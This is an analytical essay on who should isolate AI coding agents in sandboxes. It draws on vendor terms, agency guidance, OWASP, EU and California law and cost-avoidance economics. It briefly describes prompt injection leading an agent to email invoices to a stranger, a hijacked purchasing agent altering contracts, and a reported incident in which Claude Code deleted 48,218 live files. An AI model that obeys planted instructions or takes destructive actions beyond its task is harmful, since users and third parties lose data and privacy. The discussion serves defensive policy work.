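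In February 2026, Anthropic's safety page for Cowork said that users' responsibility includes messages sent, purchases made, and data accessed or changed. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* repeats this to the university's users and tells them to keep financial records and passwords out of the folders they share with Claude.

If an agent tidying invoices emailed one to a stranger, these terms would make the user responsible, even if the instruction came from an attacker's hidden text. The clause assigns responsibility between Anthropic and its customer but doesn't require the customer to use a sandbox. It also can't remove rights that the law guarantees to consumers.

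Other providers also put much of the risk on users. The Loyal Agents project compared AI companies' consumer terms in April 2026 and found that xAI offers its service "as is" and at the customer's own risk, and limits its own liability. The project also noted that a company building an agent on someone else's model can accept more responsibility in its own contract. A consumer therefore has to check both the agent maker's terms and the model supplier's.

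### What security agencies ask for

The guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies assigns duties by stage:

| Stage | Mainly for | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity and minimal permissions, and let people interrupt it |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Test agents in sandboxes, check third-party components, and provide a way to contain and reverse failures |
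| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Isolate agents, begin with little access, and make agents stop and ask when a situation is uncertain |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitor agents, keep their permissions narrow, and require human approval for high-impact actions |

The guide says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. It gives network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples. It also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. A coding agent that inherits all its user's rights doesn't meet that standard.

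But the guide doesn't specify who should switch on the sandbox. Its advice on isolation and secure defaults is for both vendors and operators, while developers need to make sure their products can support it. Claude Code includes a sandbox that Anthropic ships switched off, so Anthropic and its customers could each argue that the other is responsible for switching it on.

The guide is advice for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and has no legal force of its own. It doesn't address home users. Someone who installs Codex on a personal laptop is in effect the operator, but is unlikely to have the incident-response plan, continuous monitoring or register of approved agents that the guide recommends.

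### What OWASP asks of developers

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used advice on software security, puts most of the practical work on developers and their employers. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* tells them to run coding agents in a container, a virtual machine, a restricted shell or a temporary cloud workspace. They should also:

- block the agent's access to stored passwords and keys
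- give it short-lived credentials for the current task
- cut off its network access when the task doesn't need it
- limit how much memory, disk space and processing power it can use
- avoid automatic approval when working on unfamiliar code

OWASP also warns that an agent can still read files listed in `.gitignore`. Developers often make the mistake of relying on that list to protect password files, but it only tells Git which files to leave out.

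OWASP says that a developer who accepts and commits an agent's code is responsible for it, and that "the AI wrote it" is no excuse. This rule makes sense for code, which the developer can review before committing. It is harder to apply to an agent's actions, because a command can delete a folder before the developer has anything to review.

### Duties and liability in law

One recent European law requires companies to prevent harm, and another lets people claim compensation after harm has happened. A California law limits what defendants can argue in court.

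| Law | What it does | Applies from | Who can benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Requires makers to meet security standards, including secure defaults | 11 December 2027 for most duties | Consumers and businesses |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Provides compensation for harm from defective products | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Individuals |
| California's AB 316 | Stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy | 1 January 2026 | Anyone suing over harm from AI |

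### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, if it is supplied commercially in the EU. A coding agent that users download and install almost certainly qualifies, even if it is free of charge. The Act also covers remote services that a product needs in order to work, but not websites and online services in general.

Makers will have to supply their products with a "secure by default configuration", unless a product is made to order for a business customer and the two agree otherwise. They will also have to limit the ways an attacker could get in and reduce the damage from an incident. National authorities will be able to fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

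The Act requires each maker to assess its product's risks and apply the relevant requirements, but it doesn't mention sandboxes for AI agents. Anthropic might argue that Claude Code is already secure by default because a classifier checks risky commands. A regulator might reply that a classifier makes mistakes and that a sandbox is available. Nobody will know how authorities interpret the rule until they start to enforce it.

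Since 11 September 2026, makers have had one duty under the Act, which is to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with an initial warning within 24 hours. These reports can help authorities and other users respond, but the duty doesn't require a company to isolate its agent.

### The Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI systems, counts as a product. The previous directive, from 1985, left this uncertain. The new rules apply, through implementing national laws, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

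An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, which matters when only the company has the records of what its software did.

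Companies can't claim under the directive, and individuals can claim for destroyed or corrupted data only if they don't use it for professional purposes. A family might have a claim if a defective agent deleted its photographs or household bills, but a self-employed plumber who lost invoices the same way would have to rely on the contract or on other national law.

A claim can also fail because the owner has suffered no material loss. The directive's introduction says this may happen when the owner can recover the data at no cost, for instance from a backup. It also distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data. If an attacker copied someone's tax return and left the original in place, that person would have to rely on data protection law instead.

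Breaking the Cyber Resilience Act could make a company easier to sue. If a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise. From December 2027, an insecure default could therefore lead to both a fine and a compensation claim.

A company can't use its contract to escape liability under the directive, so a clause making the user responsible for every action wouldn't defeat a valid claim. But a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. If someone turned off Codex's sandbox with `--yolo` and then lost their photographs, the company would probably argue that they were partly at fault.

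### California's AB 316

Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

The law doesn't require anyone to install a sandbox, and it doesn't create a new right to compensation. The person suing still needs a legal basis for the claim, such as negligence.

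It also applies to individuals and businesses that use agents. Suppose an accountant in California asks an agent to tidy a client's invoices, and the agent sends them to a stranger. If the client sues, the accountant can't escape liability by saying that the agent acted on its own. The accountant could still argue that the maker was partly at fault for shipping the agent without a sandbox switched on, and the maker could reply that the accountant never turned one on.

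## Should users be responsible for isolating agents?

To isolate an agent, somebody has to build a sandbox, switch it on, decide which files the agent may reach, and keep copies of those files in case the sandbox fails. Users are well placed to choose the files and keep the copies. The makers of agents and operating systems can probably do the rest with less effort, though this depends on how much legitimate work a standard sandbox disrupts.

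### The least-cost avoider

Legal scholars often approach such questions by asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, an idea from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents*. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls the book the most important in fifty years of tort theory, which deals with when people must pay for harm they cause. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* summarises the principle as holding that, in some situations, whoever can prevent or remedy a problem most cheaply should pay to prevent it.

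According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, Calabresi wanted simpler rules that make the party who can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it, regardless of fault. The aim is to minimise the total of three kinds of cost. Primary costs are accidents and the effort of avoiding them. Secondary costs depend on how widely people share the loss, and tertiary costs are those of running the legal system.

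Suppose an agent deletes a plumber's invoices. The primary costs are the lost invoices and any time spent on sandboxes and backups. The secondary costs are lower if a million subscribers each pay a fraction of a penny than if the plumber bears the whole loss. The tertiary costs rise if a court has to work out who clicked what.

The principle is easiest to apply when one party could prevent the accident alone. An agent's maker can build a boundary but can't know which folder belongs inside it, so it makes more sense to ask, for each job, who can most easily prevent an accident.

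### What users know about their files

The best argument for giving users some of the responsibility for isolating agents is that they know which of their files matter. The owner of a folder called "old" can usually tell in seconds whether it contains rubbish or the only copy of somebody's wedding photographs. The agent's maker doesn't have this knowledge and can't engineer a replacement for it.

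But people misjudge the importance of some files and don't know that others exist. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) studied how employees handled passwords, using 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews at two companies. Employees considered personnel files and email sensitive, but often gave less weight to customer databases and financial data. Their employers had given them no guidance on this.

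Access keys are a harder case because they are often in hidden folders that an office worker never opens. Those folders tend to have the same names on every computer, so the agent's maker can block them by default.

### Choosing the risk

Users choose to run an agent, and they get the benefit. Someone who shares a whole home folder to avoid picking out the right subfolder saves a minute, so it seems fair that they should bear the risk. The Cato Institute's *Products Liability Gathering Storm* describes a similar traditional legal rule, under which people who deliberately took a known risk bore the loss alone.

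That rule assumes the person knew about the risk. An agent inherits the rights of the user's account without anyone deciding to grant them. A user who starts an agent in the invoices folder may well assume it can see only that folder.

Users and makers both benefit when an agent has broad access, because an agent that can reach more files can do more and is easier to sell. That is a reason for them to share the burden of isolating it.

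### One default for everyone

A web developer's agent needs to download software, a scientist's may need access to several large data folders, and an invoice agent needs neither. Any single default isolation setting will be too tight for some people and too loose for others.

However, users differ more in what they need an agent to reach than in what it should never reach. Hardly anyone wants an invoice-tidying agent to read their private keys, for example. A sandbox can block access to those keys by default and let each user choose the working folder. Varied needs are a good reason to make the sandbox adjustable, but not to leave it off by default.

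A more serious objection is that people may respond to a strict default by turning it off. Adams and Sasse found something similar with passwords. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote theirs down in some form, and one employee said that monthly password changes made this necessary. Getting around one rule also lowered people's regard for the company's other security rules. A sandbox that keeps blocking legitimate work could therefore leave people less safe than a looser one they would have left on.

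Adams and Sasse blamed rules that clashed with people's work, not a general resistance to security. Most users were security-conscious when they saw a need to be. At the company where threats were obvious, staff took very good care of their own passwords. Unlike a monthly password change, an agent's sandbox can make work easier by reducing the number of permission requests.

Having the sandbox on by default protects everyone who never changes the setting and would otherwise be exposed, even if some people turn it off.

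### A sandbox the agent's maker doesn't control

Under zero trust, it is odd to distrust a company's agent but rely on the same company's sandbox to contain it, because one mistake by the company could affect both. In Claude Cowork, the part that failed was a proxy Anthropic had built itself. A user who runs the agent in a virtual machine made by someone else has a second line of defence that the agent's maker can't weaken with an update.

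This is a good reason to have independent isolation, but that doesn't mean users must provide it. A user who sets up a virtual machine is relying on Apple, Docker or another supplier instead of the agent's maker. An operating system could provide the same independence without any setup by users.

The independence is weaker when one company makes both, as Microsoft and Google do. An outside inspection could help, depending on who pays for it. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares two schemes for evaluating secure products. Under the American "Orange Book" scheme, the government tested products it would rely on itself. Under the later Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories to test their products, which gave them a reason to look for the most lenient one. If agent makers choose who certifies their sandboxes, they will have the same incentive.

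### Inspecting and configuring the software

Most users can't examine an agent's code, and the model's behaviour isn't written in the code anyway. Anderson uses an example from the economist George Akerlof to show what happens when buyers can't judge quality. In it, a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car for that, so only bad cars are for sale, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

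The same could happen with agents. If customers can't tell good isolation from bad, a maker gains little by spending money on good isolation, and may lose customers if the better sandbox is more annoying to use. Even specialists such as Willison have trouble judging sandboxes, because few are well documented.

Zero trust offers a partial answer, since users don't have to understand an agent to contain it. They still have to trust the sandbox, but it is smaller and more stable than the agent, and a few specialists can inspect it for everyone else.

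Users' lack of skill is a separate problem. The companies Adams and Sasse studied had stopped generating passwords for employees and told them to invent their own, which gave users "a skilled design job without adequate training or online feedback". One employee thought a wife's maiden name would be safe from strangers. A user who has to write network rules for an agent is in much the same position, but with a harder job.

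Better tools can remove much of the need for skill. Selecting a folder requires no training. One of the companies installed a program that tried to crack employees' passwords and gave constructive advice when it succeeded. A sandbox could similarly warn users that the folder they are about to share contains access keys, but the maker will usually have to build such a tool. The evidence on permission requests also shows that many programmers approve dangerous commands even though they already have the skill.

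### Is it worth a user's time?

People who ignore advice to isolate their agents may be making a sensible decision. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that users are often right to reject security advice because following it takes up everyone's time, while only a few people would have suffered the harm it is meant to prevent.

Herley's rule is that advice does more good than harm only if

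cost of following it < reduction in risk × harm to a victim

If an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up, the average loss is 6 minutes per user per year. Advice that prevented every attack would save time overall only if it took each user less than about one second a day. Herley applies this reasoning to advice about checking web addresses for signs of phishing. If each user spent a minute a day on these checks, they would take 164 times as much time in total as phishing victims spend clearing up.

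Suppose an agent's sandbox takes 3 hours to set up and an accident takes 40 hours to repair. By Herley's rule, the sandbox is worth setting up only if it reduces the chance of an accident by at least 7.5 percentage points over its lifetime, or 2.5 points a year if it lasts three years. Many users could reasonably doubt that their risk is that high. If the maker supplies the sandbox and the user spends only 6 minutes on it, a reduction of 0.25 points over its lifetime is enough.

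Two differences make the case for isolation stronger than this suggests. First, Herley's users had little money to lose, because American banks refunded nearly all fraud. Federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days of discovering it, even if they had been careless. A refund can't restore photographs that an agent deletes. Second, hours of repair are a poor measure of some harms, since no amount of work makes a leaked tax return private again.

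Herley warns against using the worst case to persuade people, because users care about what usually happens. TechRadar called the deletion of 48,000 files "a terrifying warning about AI agents", but readers can't tell from the story how likely this is to happen to them. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the yearly risk for an ordinary user.

### A million users or one maker

Herley's reasoning also applies to sandboxes that makers turn on by default, because these can also take up every user's time. The following comparison uses invented figures for an agent with a million users.

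If a million users each spend 3 hours setting up a sandbox, the total is 3 million hours. If the maker spends 50,000 hours building one and each user spends 6 minutes learning to use it, the total is 150,000 hours. A standard sandbox will also break some people's work. If 5% of users each lose 10 hours to this, the total rises by 500,000 hours to 650,000. That is still less than a quarter of the time users would spend setting up their own.

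The next table shows how far each assumption would have to change, with the others held constant, to reverse the result.

| Assumption | In the example | The maker's sandbox costs more if this is |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a user to set up a sandbox | 3 hours | Under 39 minutes |
| Share of users whose work the default breaks | 5% | Over 28.5% |
| Time each of those users loses | 10 hours | Over 57 hours |
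| Time the maker spends | 50,000 hours | Over 2.4 million hours |
| Number of users | 1 million | Under about 21,000 |
| Extra delay for every user | None | Over about 37 seconds per working day for a year |

The maker's own time hardly matters with this many users. The extra delay is the most worrying assumption, because users can easily lose a minute a day when a sandbox blocks an agent's downloads. But the sandboxes users would have set up themselves also cause delays, so only the delay beyond that counts.

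Smaller changes can also reverse the result when combined. If good tools cut a user's set-up time to one hour and the maker's default sandbox breaks 10% of users' work, leaving isolation to users takes 1 million hours and the maker's sandbox takes 1.15 million.

The comparison unrealistically assumes that every user sets up a sandbox when asked. If only 10% did so, they would spend 300,000 hours, less than half the time required for the maker's sandbox, but 900,000 people would have no protection. Protecting them with the maker's sandbox would take another 350,000 hours, or about 23 minutes per person. If an accident wastes 40 hours, the extra time is worthwhile as long as the sandbox prevents an accident for about one in a hundred of them.

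The maker's sandbox also burdens users unevenly. The 50,000 people whose work it breaks each lose about 10 hours, when setting up their own sandbox would have taken 3. Many of them would presumably turn it off instead, so a maker that wants to keep them protected should make exceptions easy to add.

### Who bears the loss

Even makers who can isolate agents cheaply may not do it if somebody else pays for the accidents. Anderson's main example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent their security money more effectively, so they spent less and still had much less fraud.

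The countries differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that liability affects how well companies spend money as well as how much they spend. If terms of service make users responsible for everything an agent does, the agent's makers are in a similar position to the British banks.

Anderson also explains why software companies have tended to neglect security even when they knew how to improve it. In a market where the first successful product attracts most of the customers, it can be rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security also makes a platform harder for developers to work with, so a company trying to attract developers has a reason to leave it out.

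Agent makers have some reasons to prevent losses they don't pay for. A widely reported deletion of customer data is bad publicity, and large companies won't buy agents that their security staff consider unsafe. OpenAI and Cursor switched their sandboxes on by default before European law required secure defaults. Concern for reputation is less likely to prevent harms that customers never notice or can't trace to the agent, such as the theft of a password that someone uses months later.

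If an agent's maker had to pay for every loss, users would have less reason to keep backups or think before sharing a folder. American banks coped with paying for most fraud, but a bank can see how much money has left an account. An agent's maker often can't check what a deleted folder contained or what it was worth. Full compensation would therefore cost more to administer, and dishonest claims would be harder to detect.

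### Harm to other people

An agent can harm people who never chose to use it. If an accountant's agent leaks a folder of invoices, the clients suffer. A hijacked agent can also send malicious messages to other people's agents from a trusted address.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an invented case in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

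People tend to spend too little on preventing harm to others. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer user might happily pay $100 for protection against viruses, but would hardly pay $1 to stop the computer from taking part in attacks on Amazon or Microsoft. A user deciding whether to spend 3 hours on an agent's sandbox will probably also ignore other people's losses.

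One answer is to hold users liable for those losses. That could work for the accountant, who has a professional duty to clients and can buy insurance. It works badly when thousands of people each contribute a little to an attack and the victim can't identify them.

Varian proposed making network operators pay for attacks that came from their networks. The operators could then press customers to install protection, or they could include it in the subscription. For agents, the nearest equivalent to a network operator is the company that runs the model, since every session passes through its servers and many users already pay it. But that company may not control the harness, particularly when another business builds an agent on its model.

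### Blaming the missing backup

The public reaction to the deletion of 48,218 live files in September 2026 shows how readily people hold the user responsible. The developer's Reddit post received more than 1,400 replies in five days, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). A bot summarising the discussion reported a clear verdict that the developer had not followed basic development practices. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, introduced the story as "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees", rude slang for learning the consequences of one's recklessness.

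Commenters mainly advised using Git and regularly sending a copy to a remote service such as GitHub. The developer already used Git on the same computer, but after the deletion Git could only list thousands of file names, not restore the files' contents, so the useful part of the advice was to keep a copy elsewhere.

The commenters were right about backups. Users and their employers can arrange one more cheaply than an agent's maker can, and it also protects against theft, broken disks and the user's own mistakes. Readers of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* made similar comments about an earlier accident, and one wrote, "AI or no AI...backups are a must."

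But a backup only makes the loss easier to repair, and preventing the deletion was much harder for the user. The developer had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and ten of the eleven tasks had gone well. The developer would have had to realise that the test copy contained links to the live files and that a cleanup script might follow them. Isolating the agent on Windows would also have taken extra work.

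claudenews (2026), in *When an AI agent gets filesystem access*, a pseudonymous commentary, agrees that everyone should keep a remote copy, but objects to the smugness of the replies. Many developers wouldn't think about Windows links unless they had already had trouble with them. The commentary wants agents to ask for clearer confirmation before destructive actions, and to refuse to touch folders that lead outside the expected workspace unless the user has agreed.

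A maker could add such a check once for all its users, but it wouldn't have helped if the live files were inside the workspace. Asking for confirmation might not have helped either, because the developer wanted the agent to delete the old test copy. A limit on the number of deletions would have been more reliable. The old copy contained 7,332 files, so a script that had to stop after 10,000 deletions would have spared most of the live ones.

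A reader of the Tom's Hardware story compared Claude Code to "my friend's kid who's good with computers" and argued that neither should be able to destroy a person's data. The comparison supports limiting the agent's access but doesn't establish who should limit it, since most people would blame whoever gave the child the password.

In *Don't Get Me Started*, a column for software developers about Herley's paper, Platt (2011) blames developers who tell users to do things the developers should know users won't do. Agent makers can predict that many users will have no recent backup. Users should still keep one, but makers have a reason to design their agents for people who don't.

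The Reddit replies are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. They came from people who follow a forum about Claude, many of them presumably programmers. These people were also replying after the files were gone, when it was easier to see what the user should have done.

### Dividing the work

These arguments point to different parties for different jobs:

| Job | Who should do it | Why |
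|---|---|---|
| Include a sandbox and switch it on | The agent's maker | The same work serves every user |
| Enforce the limits | The operating system | It can cover every agent, and agent makers can't weaken it |
| Set limits for company files | The employer | It knows which files are sensitive and bears much of the loss |
| Choose the folder for a task | The user | Nobody else knows what the task needs |
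| Keep a backup elsewhere | The user or employer | It protects against many other dangers too |

The first of these has official support. The US national cybersecurity strategy, quoted in Security MEA's *Secure by Design*, calls for moving the burden from individuals and small businesses to the organisations "most capable and best positioned to reduce risks for all of us". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives more detail in its own *Secure by Design*, a guide it wrote with other American agencies and partners from twelve other countries. The October 2023 version, reproduced in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview*, also applies to makers of AI software.

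The agencies argue that "the complexity of security configuration should not be a customer problem". They want products to be safe without extra set-up or payment, and compare security features to the seatbelts included in every new car. They also say the burden should not fall "solely" on the customer, which leaves users with some of it.

The agencies concede that this may raise development costs and that small companies may struggle. In the invented example, a maker with fewer than about 21,000 users would spend more time building a sandbox than its users would save. Sharing the software would help, and Anthropic has already published the code of its sandbox runtime. If reusing software cut the work from 50,000 hours to 5,000, that threshold would fall to about 2,100 users.

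The agencies also ask makers to publish what they learn from customers, such as how many use strong authentication. Agent makers could similarly publish how many users have turned off the sandbox and what they were doing when they did. That would show whether strict defaults drive people away and which limits need loosening.

### Isolation by the operating system

An operating system could apply one set of limits to every agent, including agents from small or careless makers. It could also show the same folder picker each time, so users would learn only one way to grant access. Because the operating system would enforce the user's choice, an agent's maker couldn't quietly expand the agent's access.

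But an operating-system sandbox doesn't protect anyone if programs can easily avoid it. Anderson notes that Windows NT had access controls, but they were often irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator rights. A sandbox would achieve just as little if every agent asked for access to the whole disk during installation and users agreed. The platform would have to make narrow access the easy choice and broad access rare, even though some developers would complain.

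An operating system also can't tell whether the user wanted a particular invoice deleted, so the harness still has to handle such decisions.

### Employer policy

An employer can correct some of the mistakes that Adams and Sasse found, because it knows that a customer database is sensitive even if its staff don't. Anthropic lets company administrators list the folders that employees may share with Cowork. An administrator could allow project folders and exclude payroll, and employees would then choose which of the allowed folders to share.

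The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. If they don't do this before an accident, an employee who followed the company's instructions may be blamed for it.

Employers can also make rules that don't suit the work. Adams and Sasse blame a lack of communication between security staff, who didn't understand users' tasks, and users, who didn't understand the threats. They recommend treating users as partners. For agents, that could mean testing limits with a few teams before applying them to everyone, and explaining why agents can't open a certain folder. This doesn't help people at home, who depend on the agent maker's defaults.

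### Users who switch protection off

Someone who knowingly removes a working sandbox has a weaker claim against the maker than someone who never had one. *Secure by Design* says products should make customers "acutely aware" that departing from the safe defaults makes an attack more likely to succeed. A user who reads a clear warning and goes ahead has deliberately taken a known risk, as in the traditional legal rule.

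Holding users responsible for overriding warnings is fair only if the warnings are clear and rare. "The agent will be able to read and delete everything in your account" is more informative than "Elevated risk". Herley examined browser warnings about faulty security certificates and found that, as far as anyone could tell, every one users saw was a false alarm. People who learn that warnings are usually wrong will click through them, and their clicks show little about what they understood.

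The user also needs a realistic alternative to turning the sandbox off. If a faulty update makes the sandbox block every command, people have to turn it off to get any work done, and the maker caused that. A developer who turns off a working sandbox to avoid adding one folder to a list does have an alternative. Makers can reduce the temptation by offering a narrow exception first and by switching the sandbox back on when the task ends.

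Users who remove one protection should be responsible only for losses that protection would have prevented. Someone who lets an agent connect to any website has accepted a greater risk that files will leak, but not that the agent will delete a folder it had no permission to change. Users also can't accept a risk on behalf of others. An accountant who turns off the sandbox may have no claim against the maker, but the clients whose invoices leak never saw the warning and so didn't accept the risk.
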